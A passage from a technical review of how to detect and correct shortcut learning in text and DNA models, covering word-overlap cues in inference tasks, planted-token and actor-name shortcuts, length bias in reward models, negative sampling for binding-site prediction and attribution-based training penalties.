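In text, composition corresponds to which words occur, how often, and how long the text is, while mechanism corresponds to what the sentence means. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events, so a model that only counts words can't tell them apart. Most of the audit applies directly to text. An auditor can train a classifier on word counts alone, attribute predictions to words, and write pairs of sentences that differ in a single respect.

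### Words carry meaning

The analogy with DNA is limited because words, unlike bases, have meaning by themselves. A single G carries almost no information for a cell, but "dreadful" in a film review usually describes the film. A word-count model can therefore classify reviews well by using words that are relevant to the label, so its success is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a k-mer model's success on DNA would be.

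Natural language inference is closer to the DNA case. The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The answer depends on how the sentences relate, so individual words should have little influence on the prediction. But in common datasets, hypotheses that share many words with the premise tend to follow from it, and words like "never" are more common in contradictions.

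A rule based on word overlap alone can serve as the composition-only model. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a rule that assigns one of the three labels according to the share of words the two sentences have in common. The rule reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 57% on the unfiltered data but 40% on the benchmark's hard subset.

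*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) combined an automated search with edits to the examples to find which cues models use. A language model proposed surface patterns in MNLI, a large inference dataset, and statistical tests kept ten that were associated with a label, including word overlap, negation and hypothesis length. A language model then rewrote examples to remove each pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, and the researchers measured how far the probability of the associated label fell. BERT, an early transformer, depended on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a variant with more extensive pretraining, depended on six. One pattern was strongly associated with contradiction in the data (odds ratio 10), but neither model depended on it.

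The same procedure found no shortcuts in BERT models that classify film reviews. None of the five word patterns tested on one dataset, or the eight on another, had a significant effect. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words are relevant to the task. However, the edits had to preserve meaning, so a model that merely counts positive and negative words would also barely change its output if "terrible" became "awful". The result suggests that the models don't depend on particular words, but it doesn't show that they use the meaning of whole sentences.

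Automated searches can also miss a well-known shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes another search on MNLI in which no variant proposed word overlap. Statistics on single sentences can't represent a relation between two sentences, and the language model that read the pairs mostly suggested features of style and complexity. Auditors should therefore add known cues by hand.

HANS is an existing test for reliance on word overlap. It consists of sentence pairs with high overlap, only half of which are valid inferences. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't imply "The doctor paid the actor". Guessing gives 50% accuracy. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, BERT scored about 52% and RoBERTa 74%. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a small but much newer language model. A small model might score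 this low because it can't do the task, not because it relies on overlap. Reporting accuracy separately for valid and invalid pairs would help distinguish the two, because a model that relies on overlap gets nearly all the valid pairs right and nearly all the invalid ones wrong.

### Planting a token that fixes the label

Before trusting an attribution map of a text model, an auditor can check whether the method finds a shortcut whose location is known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a protocol for this. They worked with short film reviews, longer film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not, and planted three kinds of shortcut:

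- *single token*: an invented token determines the label
- *token in context*: the token determines the label only if another special token is also present
- *ordered pair*: two invented tokens both occur, and whichever comes first determines the label

They copied real examples, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label according to the shortcut. The copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also added one of the tokens to some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that one token alone did not predict the label.

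Two checks confirmed that the models used the planted tokens. On test examples where only these tokens indicated the label, models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. On ordinary test examples, average accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a standard test would not have exposed the shortcut.

The researchers then measured the share of planted tokens that an attribution method ranked at the top (first for a single token, the top two for a pair). The table shows the results for short reviews. The LSTM is an older type of network that processes words one after another.

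| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word or mask reference | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
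| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, so its gradient is also a list, which the analyst has to reduce to a single score. Using the gradient's length, the square root of the sum of its squared values, worked almost perfectly for BERT. Using the average of the values lowered the single-token result from 0.99 to about 0.4. For the LSTM, gradient length typically found only one token of a pair. The choice of reference also mattered, as it did with DNA. Replacing a reference of zeros with BERT's mask token raised the single-token result of integrated gradients from 0.29 to 0.71.

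Bastings and colleagues recommend gradient length for finding simple word shortcuts in BERT. But these scores are never negative and don't add up to the model's output, so they can locate a shortcut but can't measure how much of the prediction comes from it. When the shortcut is an ordered pair of tokens, even a perfect ranking highlights only the two tokens. The auditor has to swap them to learn that their order matters.

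The results come from one training run per model, and the planted cues were perfectly reliable, which real cues rarely are. Auditors would therefore do better to repeat the protocol on their own model than to choose a method from this table. The protocol also doesn't cover shortcuts based on length or word overlap, which aren't tied to any particular token.

### A phrase's own contribution and its context

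Whether a model reads a sentence or just adds up its words depends on interactions. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, illustrate the problem with the phrase "not interesting". Suppose a sentiment model gives these scores, where positive numbers mean a favourable review and a blank is a masked word:

| Sentence | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The film is not interesting | −2.0 |
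| The film is interesting | +1.8 |
| The film is not ___ | −0.6 |
| The film is ___ | 0 |

Masking "interesting" in the full sentence raises the score from −2.0 to −0.6, so this method assigns the word −1.4, as if it were a criticism. The word's Shapley value is +0.2, the average of −1.4 and the +1.8 it adds when "not" is absent. The Shapley value of "not" is −2.2. Neither method shows that the model treats "interesting" as praise and reverses it after "not".

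*Contextual decomposition*, which Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced in 2018, tries to isolate what a phrase contributes by itself. It splits every value h inside the network into β, which comes only from the phrase, and γ, which involves the other words. A linear step applies its weights to each part separately. For a nonlinear function σ, leaving out bias terms, the rule is

β′ = ½[σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)] + ½[σ(β) − σ(0)]

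This is the Shapley value of β when β and γ are the only two players. It still depends on the context. If σ sets negative values to zero and β = 2, then β′ is 1 when γ = −3 but 2 when γ = 1. The phrase's contribution, which is supposed to be independent of the other words, doubles when only those words change.

Jin and colleagues therefore average over many contexts, which they sample from a language model:

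β′ = average over sampled γ of [σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)]

With sampled values of −3, −1 and 1 for γ, the differences are 0, 1 and 2, so β′ is 1 whatever the actual sentence contains. A simpler version, *sampling and occlusion*, needs only the model's output. It replaces the words near the phrase with sampled ones, measures how much masking the phrase changes the output, and averages this change over the samples.

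If nine in ten sampled contexts for "interesting" contain no negation, its score is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × (−1.4), or about +1.5. Suppose that "not" scores −0.5 in the same way and the whole phrase scores −2.0. The interaction is then

−2.0 − (1.5 − 0.5) = −3.0

A model that only adds up word scores would give the phrase +1.0, with no interaction. A model that counts pairs of neighbouring words could still pass this test, so an auditor should also try more distant negations, as in "I can't say that I found it interesting".

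In a BERT sentiment model, sampling and occlusion scores correlated at 0.66 with human ratings of the same phrases, compared with 0.31 for contextual decomposition and 0.41 for plain masking. The differences were smaller for an LSTM (0.56, 0.47 and 0.49, respectively). But agreement with people, like motif recovery, is a poor test of faithfulness if the model relies on a shortcut.

### Actors' names as a shortcut

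In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names in film reviews as shortcuts, which are more natural than invented tokens. Their dataset, ActorCorr, contains excerpts from IMDB reviews, most of them two sentences around an actor's name. The researchers used software to find the names so they could replace them with those of other actors of the same gender. In the training data, a "Good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and a "Bad" actor only in negative ones. One such pair was Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage.

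The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on 24,862 reviews. In the main experiment, only 0.3% of these, about 72, contained a planted name. They then tested it on about 10,000 other reviews, each with the original actor, the Good actor and the Bad actor. The table gives the average accuracy of four models, each trained with a different pair of names:

| Reviews | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
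| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 29.8 points in positive reviews and 36.5 in negative ones, or 33 on average. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the models correctly classified at most 7% of negative reviews that mentioned the Good actor. At 0.1%, or roughly 24 reviews, the Good actor lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 15 points for two of the four name pairs and by less than one point for the other two.

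#### Where the decision forms

GPT-2's main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process it at each position. To find the components responsible for the shortcut, Eshuijs and colleagues used *path patching*. They ran the model on a positive review with the Bad actor's name and on a copy with a neutral name. They then repeated the first run with one component's activity replaced by its activity from the second, and recorded how the model's preference between the two labels changed.

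A few attention heads near the end of the network accounted for most of the direct effect, and one in the last layer had the largest. These heads, which the researchers call *label heads*, attended more to the planted name than to random names. Further patching showed that their information came largely from the first feed-forward layer.

The decision therefore forms early in the text, although the heads that act on it are late in the network. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activity at the name can't reflect anything later in the review. That activity already favours a label, and the label heads pass this preference to the output. Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision, but the rest of the review can still outweigh it.

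As a check, they copied only this pathway's activity from the Bad-actor run into a run with a random name. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% in the Bad-actor run itself. The pathway thus explains a little over half of the effect in positive reviews and about two thirds in negative reviews.

#### Tracing label heads back to words

The same paper turns this finding into an attribution method, *head-based token attribution*. It selects the heads whose output most strongly favours one label and scores each token i as

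score(i) = Σ over selected heads of (attention to i) × (label preference of what the head copies from i)

The label preference is the difference between the logits of the two labels. If a head gives 60% of its attention to a name and the information it copies from the name favours "negative" by 5 units, the name's score is 3 units towards "negative". Apart from bias terms and normalisation, one head's scores add up to its direct effect on the output. The scores leave out the feed-forward layers and the unselected heads, so they don't account for the whole prediction.

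For the detection test, the researchers made two versions of each of 1,000 positive reviews, one with the planted name, Bad actor, and one with a random name, and checked whether the planted name got the larger score. Head-based attribution and LIME separated the two groups about equally well by AUC, and both did better than integrated gradients. The gap between the groups was wider for head-based attribution, which makes it easier to set a threshold. It also takes much less compute than LIME, because it needs one run of the model while LIME needs at least a thousand.

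Finding planted names is easier than finding an unknown shortcut, because the test compares only names and the method came from studying the same kind of shortcut. On reviews without planted names, the method highlighted the "10" in the rating "4/10", a known natural shortcut. But if a model gathers the meaning of a sentence at the final full stop, the method could wrongly mark the full stop as the important token.

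#### Disabling the heads

Finally, Eshuijs and colleagues disabled the label heads in one model:

| Reviews | Actor | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | Good | 97.7% | 89.4% |
| Positive | Bad | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | Good | 31.6% | 61.8% |
| Negative | Bad | 88.7% | 74.8% |

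The average drop in accuracy from a misleading name shrank from 30 points to 6, and accuracy with the original actors hardly changed. Accuracy fell where the name agreed with the label, as expected when a model loses a shortcut that was helping it. The Good actor still lowered accuracy by 11 points in negative reviews, while the Bad actor lowered it by less than one point in positive reviews. Disabling randomly chosen heads from the same layers would be a useful control.

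### An apparent length shortcut in large language models

In large language models, predictions can also depend on very few words. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) reports that masking about two of the highest-ranked input tokens was enough, on average, to change a model's wrong answer. A correct answer may also depend on two words, so this sensitivity alone doesn't indicate a shortcut.

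*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of a method for finding heads that supposedly cause social bias. The method asks a model questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counts as unfair if it chooses a group and fair if it declines or hedges. The method scores each head separately for unfair and fair answers, then selects the heads that score highly only for unfair ones.

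Declining to choose a group takes more words than choosing one, so the method might be finding heads that respond to length. Alam tested this by rescoring the heads on long versus short answers, ignoring fairness. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of −0.950 in Qwen-2.5-7B and −0.768 in Llama-3.1-8B, which looked like strong evidence of a length shortcut.

Alam then varied length deliberately, giving the same 60 questions with four different instructions and keeping the selected heads fixed:

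| Instruction | Correlation of head score with length | Correlation with unfair label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer directly | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Reason step by step | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Explain in detail | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| Use one short sentence | −0.025 | +0.725 |

Across all the answers, the correlation between score and length was −0.758, but it was inconsistent within the groups. It was near zero for one-sentence answers, which is weak evidence by itself because these answers averaged ten tokens and varied little in length. Stronger evidence is that the instructions explained 64% of the variance in the scores, and their effects didn't follow the order of length. After adjusting for the other variables, scores were high for the shortest answers (about 10 tokens) and the longest (about 384) but low for those in between (about 165), a pattern that a response to length alone wouldn't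 produce.

The experiment doesn't show that the heads respond to unfairness either. Among the one-sentence answers, the unfair ones were almost exactly the ones that named a social group, partly because the labelling rule requires an unfair answer to name a group. The heads might therefore respond only to words such as "men". Answers that name both groups without choosing one would be the matched control. Disabling the heads didn't help to identify them as a source of bias, because the rate of unfair answers didn't fall for any set that Alam tested.

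### Length in reward models

Length is a better-established problem in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers to guide its training. They often give longer answers higher scores. But length can be a legitimate sign of a better answer, just as AT content can be a legitimate sign of a promoter. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which weakening the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

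Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, looked for neurons whose activity correlated with length, word overlap with the prompt or formatting. Most of these neurons were in early layers. FsfairX, one of the reward models they tested, chose the better answer in 95.1% of pairs where that answer was longer but only 77.9% where it was shorter. Holding the selected neurons at their median activity changed these figures to 95.3% and 78.0%, while subtracting a simple length penalty changed them to 93.5% and 85.1%. The small effect of holding the neurons fixed suggests that correlation with length is a poor way to find the parts of a model that produce its preference for long answers.

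An exact decomposition can mislead in a similar way. A reward model's output is a weighted sum of what its layers add to the final internal state, so it splits exactly into one contribution per component. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared each component's contribution to the effect of replacing its activity during a preferred answer with its activity during a rejected one. The average rank correlation was −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in another. In one example, the last feed-forward layer contributed the most, but replacing the activity of the first feed-forward layer had the largest effect.

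The comparison used only three pairs of answers per model, but some disagreement is expected because changing an early layer alters everything that later layers compute, while the decomposition credits each component only with what it adds directly. Head-based token attribution also counts only direct effects, so the experiment that disabled the label heads is better evidence of their role than the attribution scores are.

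## Correcting the shortcut through data and training

An auditor who finds a harmful compositional shortcut can change the training data, the loss function or the model's inputs. Changing the data is the least intrusive option because the model and its training procedure stay the same. Changing the inputs is the most intrusive because it alters the model itself and the information required for every later prediction.

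### Choosing the negatives

Models of protein binding usually learn from ChIP-seq, an experiment that finds the stretches of DNA a protein binds in cells. ChIP-seq provides positive examples but no reliable negatives, since a suitable site may be unbound only because the cell has packed that DNA too tightly for the protein to reach. Researchers therefore make or select negatives themselves, and their method determines which differences between positives and negatives a model can exploit.

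In *How negative sampling shapes the performance of transcription factor binding site prediction*, Tourne, De Waele and colleagues (2026) compared five negative sampling methods on 115 combinations of a protein and a cell line. They trained a small convolutional network on 101-base sequences with each set of negatives, then tested it on negatives of the same kind and on more realistic ones. The more realistic negatives were stretches of DNA that another experiment, ATAC-seq, had shown to be accessible but that the protein didn't bind.

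| Training negatives | Matched on | What a model can still exploit | AUC, same kind of negatives | AUC, realistic negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled positives | base counts | all words of two or more bases | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Dinucleotide-shuffled positives | counts of neighbouring pairs | words of three or more bases | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Other proteins' binding sites | cell line, similar dinucleotide frequencies | motifs and other longer words | 0.77 | 0.78 |
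| DNA 101–200 bases away | region of the genome | any difference between a site and its flanks, including GC content | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Similar DNA from elsewhere | length, GC content, repeats | dinucleotides and longer words | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Realistic negatives | accessibility | any difference in composition | 0.89 | 0.89 |

#### Shuffled negatives create a new shortcut

The networks trained on simple shuffles scored best on their own test sets and worst on realistic negatives. They had mostly learned to tell real DNA from shuffled DNA, which is easy because C comes directly before G far more often in shuffled sequences than in most human DNA. In one cell line, Tourne and colleagues found that these networks did about as well on other proteins' datasets as on their own, so the networks had learned little about any particular protein.

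Dinucleotide shuffles remove that cue but leave others. Krützfeldt, Schubach and Kircher (2020), in *The impact of different negative training data on regulatory sequence predictions*, trained models to recognise 300-base stretches of open chromatin. A gapped k-mer classifier trained on dinucleotide shuffles had a mean AUC of 0.96 against shuffles but 0.64 against natural negatives. When they trained it on natural negatives instead, its AUC was 0.90 on those and 0.83 on shuffles. The shuffles contained more 8-mers that are rare in the human genome, and the neural networks trained on them learned to detect rarer 8-mers.

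*SeqGL Identifies Context-Dependent Binding Signals in Genome-Wide Regulatory Element Maps* had already described dinucleotide shuffles as "easy" negatives, but they remain common. In the 2026 comparison, simply scanning for the protein's known motif worked about as well as a network trained on them. (The paper's conclusion puts the scan ahead, but its detailed comparison shows a fairly even split.)

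Shuffles that preserve longer words make the task harder. With 7-mer shuffles, Krützfeldt and colleagues found about 46 matches to known motifs in each negative and 47 in each positive, so motif counts hardly separated the classes. Models trained on these shuffles recognised regions open in only one cell type better than models trained on 2-mer shuffles, but worse than models trained on natural negatives. For the two neural networks, the gap to natural negatives was almost 7 points of AUC.

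#### What natural negatives leave behind

Using natural DNA with similar GC and repeat content as negatives gave the best model in 593 of 690 comparisons, but almost never for the protein CTCF. It also did less well on some other measures, such as precision. The software that selects these negatives doesn't fully match GC content. Krützfeldt and colleagues found too few matches for GC-rich positives even at the strictest setting, so GC content remained a usable cue. Tourne and colleagues used the same software and found matches for just over 78% of positives on average. If the unmatched positives were mostly GC-rich, their networks had this cue too.

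A compositional cue could also raise the score on the realistic test, whose negatives are accessible but not matched to the positives in composition, so that test wouldn't necessarily reveal the shortcut. The networks trained on GC-matched DNA also predicted other proteins' binding sites well. Tourne and colleagues attribute this to something the sites have in common, and that could be composition. Networks trained with other proteins' sites as negatives scored near chance on this cross-protein test, so they weren't using whatever the sites share. However, their AUC on realistic negatives was lower, at 0.78 instead of 0.86.

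Strict matching can also remove real biological signal. When Krützfeldt and colleagues predicted enhancer activity in a laboratory assay, the models with the loosest GC matching did best. GC content correlated with activity in that assay (0.24), and many active promoters lie in GC-rich DNA. Negatives that resemble the positives too closely may also be binding sites that the experiment missed.

A direct check is to retrain the composition-only model on the matched data. If its AUC is still well above 0.5, the auditor needs to match on more than GC content, as Han and Kim's GC-matched data showed. One option is to choose negatives that get the same composition-only score as the positives. Another is to keep all the sequences and weight each one so that composition and label become independent:

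weight(g, y) = P(g) · P(y) / P(g, y)

Let g be the composition group and y the label. Suppose the classes are the same size, and 80% of positives but only 20% of negatives are GC-rich. GC-rich positives get a weight of 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, and GC-rich negatives get 0.25/0.1 = 2.5. Weighting keeps every sequence, but a sequence from a rare combination counts four times as much as one from a common combination, and so does any error in its label.

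Another option is to mix several kinds of negatives, because a cue that identifies shuffled sequences won't identify natural DNA. *Towards More Robust Transcription Factor Binding Site Classifiers Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (Megyeri and Pap, 2025) reports that binding-site classifiers did worse on examples unlike their training data, and that adding batches of such examples to training made them more robust.

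### Training on pairs with equal composition

The loss function can also reward a model for getting the arrangement right. Cheng and Zhang propose training genomic language models to distinguish structured sequences from scrambled ones, but they didn't test the proposal. A standard way to do it is with pairs. In each pair, x⁺ has its elements in the right places and x⁻ has the same composition in the wrong arrangement. If s is the model's score, the loss is

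pair loss = ln(1 + exp(−[s(x⁺) − s(x⁻)]))

total loss = prediction error + λ × average pair loss

where λ sets how much the pairs matter. Any part of the score that depends only on composition is equal for x⁺ and x⁻ and cancels. A model that uses nothing else has a pair loss of ln 2, or 0.69, however strongly it responds to GC content. To do better it has to learn something about order. If it scores x⁺ higher by 3, the loss falls to 0.05.

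The pair loss doesn't discourage the model from using composition, though. A model could learn the arrangement and keep the shortcut, because the shortcut still lowers prediction error. Contrastive pairs therefore work best with matched negatives.

Dinucleotide shuffles of x⁺ would fit the definition of x⁻, but a model could again learn to recognise shuffled DNA. A small edit is safer, such as swapping the UP element with nine bases of the spacer. The edit may leave unusual junctions, so x⁺ should contain a similar swap between two stretches of background. The labels must also be correct. A misplaced UP element reliably stops helping, but Cheng and Zhang point out that enhancers in animals and plants tolerate more flexible spacing, so a rearranged enhancer might still work. Laboratory measurements of both versions would show whether it does.

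*NyxBind* uses contrastive learning to help a genomic language model distinguish similar binding motifs. Success at this task wouldn't show that the model can distinguish different arrangements of the same motifs.

### Penalising attribution on forbidden features

If the auditor can say which features the model shouldn't use, the loss can penalise their attributions during training:

loss = prediction error + λ × Σᵢ (mᵢ · aᵢ)²

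The mask mᵢ is 1 for a forbidden feature and 0 for any other, and aᵢ is the feature's attribution. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used the gradient of the summed log-probabilities as the attribution because it takes little computation.

They tested the penalty on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of grey depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in testing. With the squares masked, its test accuracy rose to about 96%, which matched the same network's accuracy on pictures without squares.

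The weight λ is hard to choose because a model that uses the shortcut will score better on a validation set that also contains it. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the prediction error and the penalty are of similar size. At much higher values, their network did no better than guessing. Masks for a few examples can be enough to change which rule a network learns. In a toy image task, providing masks for 50 examples, or 0.2% of the data, made the network switch rules, provided that every training batch included some of them.

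Another version of the method is for auditors who don't know what to forbid. It trains a model, masks the features with the largest slopes, trains a second model under that mask, and repeats. An expert then chooses among models that are accurate for different reasons. On the digits, one repetition was enough to recover normal accuracy.

#### A penalty for DNA that needs no mask

Masks are hard to apply to GC content in DNA because it has no specific location. Masking everything outside the known motifs would also stop the model from using undiscovered ones. *Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models* (Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2020) instead proposes penalising attribution maps that fluctuate rapidly along the sequence. A motif produces a bump at least six or seven bases wide, while a model that counts every G and C as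 positive evidence and every A and T as negative evidence produces a map that jumps up and down from one base to the next.

A Fourier transform separates the two by expressing the map as a sum of waves. If m̂ᵢ is the share of the wave that completes i cycles along the sequence, the penalty is

penalty = 1 − Σᵢ wᵢ · m̂ᵢ

The weight wᵢ is 1 for slow waves and falls gradually for waves too fast to represent motifs. The cutoff is roughly 150 cycles in a 1,000-base sequence. The penalty lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on how many motifs there are or where they occur.

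Tseng and colleagues trained networks with and without it to predict protein binding or open DNA. The accuracies are the best of 30 training runs, and the last column shows how much more alike the attribution maps from different runs became:

| Prediction task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Increase in similarity between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPI1 binding | 88.0% | 88.3% | 40% |
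| GATA2 binding | 85.5% | 86.2% | 33% |
| Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2 binding | 84.6% | 85.4% | 21% |
| Open DNA in K562 cells | 90.0% | 90.4% | 63% |

The Fourier penalty made the attribution maps considerably more stable and slightly improved accuracy. On simulated sequences, it raised the share of attribution that fell on motifs from 22% to 66%. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises large weights, improved the SPI1 network's predictions more than the Fourier penalty did. However, the maps from the network trained with weight decay overlapped less with the measured binding regions than those from a network trained without any penalty.

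The evidence on GC content is weaker. Tseng and colleagues simulated positives with up to 4 percentage points more GC than the negatives, and found that the penalised network's attributions gave little distinct weight to the background G's and C's. But the penalty had constrained the shape of those same attributions during training. A more independent test would be to vary a sequence's GC content and record how the prediction changed, which they didn't do. A long run of G's and C's can also produce a smooth attribution map, which the penalty wouldn't discourage.

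#### Low attribution doesn't prove that the feature is unused

A model can reduce its attribution to a forbidden feature while still using it. Suppose a shortcut z is either 0 or 1 in every training example, and the model computes

f(z) = 3z² − 2z³

Suppose a model's output is 3z² − 2z³, where z is 1 when the shortcut is present and 0 when it is absent. The output rises from 0 to 1 when the shortcut appears, so the model depends on it completely. But the slope, 6z(1 − z), is zero at both values, so a gradient penalty measured on the training examples would also be zero. This problem can arise with one-hot DNA because every number in the input is 0 or 1.

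Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, showed that penalising a model's gradient for a feature at the training points can still leave the model using that feature elsewhere. They trained a small network on points in a plane and penalised its slope in the vertical direction. The boundary between the classes was almost vertical at every training point, as intended, but it curved between the points, so height still affected the network's prediction. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. They also proved for a simpler kind of model that a gradient penalty works everywhere only if the model is very smooth, which can prevent it from learning the features it should use.

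Their alternative is to change the forbidden features and require the prediction to stay correct:

loss = error(x) + α × largest error(x + m · ε) over all allowed changes ε

For DNA, one could place the same motifs in backgrounds with 40%, 50% and 60% GC content and give all the resulting sequences the same label. This wouldn't require gradients or fractional bases.

This method has trouble with cues that are spread over many features, such as GC content, which is spread over hundreds of bases. Heo and colleagues analysed a linear model with D forbidden features that all equal the label and one legitimate feature that equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. After training with random changes to the forbidden features, the legitimate feature gets a weight of K/(K + D). With K = 10 and D = 100, that is only 9% of the total weight. Searching for the worst change is also harder when there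 are many features, so Heo and colleagues recommend combining the method with a gradient penalty.

#### Controlling the slope between the examples

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, answer the objection by penalising the largest slope anywhere near a training example:

loss = error(x) + λ × largest ‖m · ∇f(x + m · ξ)‖ over all ‖ξ‖ < ε

In the example above, the slope reaches 1.5 halfway between 0 and 1, so the penalty detects it if ε is more than 0.5. If the slope never exceeds δ within the range, changing the forbidden features by ε changes the output by at most about δ × ε. A small penalty therefore limits the model's actual response to the feature.

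Finding the largest slope exactly is intractable for a large network. Ghitu and colleagues tried random sampling, a directed search, and a method that calculates an upper bound. Only the upper bound comes with a guarantee, since the other two can miss the maximum. The table gives average accuracy, followed by accuracy on the worst group of test examples, which is typically a group that the shortcut misleads:

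| Dataset | No penalty | Gradient penalty | New penalty (variant) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits with grey squares | 63.9%, 22.4% | 92.2%, 85.4% | 97.0%, 94.7% (upper bound) |
| Film reviews with a planted cue | 50.0%, 0.1% | 71.4%, 64.7% | 86.8%, 83.0% (search) |
| Photographs of skin lesions | 82.0%, 51.7% | 72.5%, 63.0% | 87.3%, 78.2% (sampling) |

On the skin photographs, where coloured patches were the shortcut, the plain gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy by almost 10 points. The new penalty improved both. These results answer the objection for images and, less firmly, for text, where worst-group accuracy varied by about 12 points between runs.

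This solution is less complete for DNA because the range ε has to be large enough to turn one base into another, and calculated bounds loosen as the range and the number of layers grow. The penalty also covers only masked positions, so it can't stop a model from estimating GC content from the unmasked ones.

The importance score can be part of the problem. *AttnGen* (Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi, 2026) is a training method that masks the positions it ranks as least important. It raised accuracy at classifying DNA as human or worm from 95.8% to 96.7%. But its formula calculates each position's importance only from the internal representation of the base there. Every A in a sequence therefore appears to get the same score, wherever it is, so a method like this can't direct a model towards motifs in particular places.

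### Giving the model composition as a separate input

Another approach is to calculate GC content, motif matches or spacings in advance and give them to the model alongside the sequence. Yang (2026), in *Robust Machine Learning for Regulatory Sequence Modeling*, added motif features to models trained on simulated data and overall GC content to models trained on a reporter assay, which measures how strongly many DNA sequences drive a gene. Both additions reduced error on ordinary test data and made the models more robust when the biology of the sequences shifted, but they gave little protection against strong assay noise.

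These gains in accuracy don't show that the models relied less on composition. A model that receives GC content as a number may well use it more, because the feature is easier to extract. That may have been appropriate in the reporter assay, if GC content still predicted activity in the shifted data.

An explicit input looks as though it would separate composition from the rest. Suppose the model is

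f(x) = h(x) + b · GC(x)

where h is a network that reads the sequence. The network can calculate GC content too, so for any number c,

h(x) + b · GC(x) = [h(x) − c · GC(x)] + (b + c) · GC(x)

The predictions are identical, but the apparent effect of GC content is b in one case and b + c in the other. Setting the GC input to a constant would remove only the part that passes through b. To remove the rest, the auditor has to restrict h, for example by training it on GC-matched data or by first fitting the composition part as a separate bias model.

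Giving the model only motif features, without the sequence, would restrict it more strictly. It could not learn anything missing from the motif list, and it would need distances as separate features to learn spacing. But GC-rich motifs occur more often by chance in GC-rich DNA, so their counts would still carry some information about composition.

### Checking the corrected model

Every correction affects some of the tests that auditors use to find the shortcut, so a repeat audit needs sequences and methods that the correction didn't use. A model trained on shuffled negatives will give low scores to shuffled sequences because they are shuffled. Its average output on shuffles, which normally reveals reliance on composition, would then be low even if the model still used GC content on natural DNA. Likewise, a model trained with an attribution penalty will have clean attribution maps whether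 or not the shortcut is gone.

| Correction | A more independent test |
| --- | --- |
| shuffled negatives | natural sequences of matching composition |
| GC-matched negatives | a composition-only model with longer k-mers, and motifs placed in backgrounds of different GC content |
| contrastive pairs | elements and spacings that were absent from the pairs |
| attribution penalty | changes in the prediction when composition changes |
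| explicit GC input | sequences in which GC content and the motif disagree, with the input recalculated for each |

An auditor who used one set of conflicting sequences to choose λ needs a different set for the final test. Several training runs are also advisable, since a correction may work in one run and fail in the next.

The results should be reported separately for sequences where composition agrees with the label and those where it doesn't. Accuracy will usually fall in the first group, as it did when Eshuijs and colleagues disabled GPT-2's label heads. Suppose a correction has these effects:

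| Test sequences | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| composition agrees with the label | 95% | 90% |
| composition disagrees with the label | 55% | 80% |

The correction costs 5 points in the first group and gains 25 in the second. If composition agrees with the label in a share p of the sequences that the model will meet, the correction improves overall accuracy when

5p < 25(1 − p), or p < 0.83

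Accuracy would fall from 91% to 89% when scanning a genome much like the training data, where composition might agree 90% of the time, but would rise from 75% to 85% on a set of designed promoters where it agrees only half the time.

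## Removing a known measurement bias with a separate model

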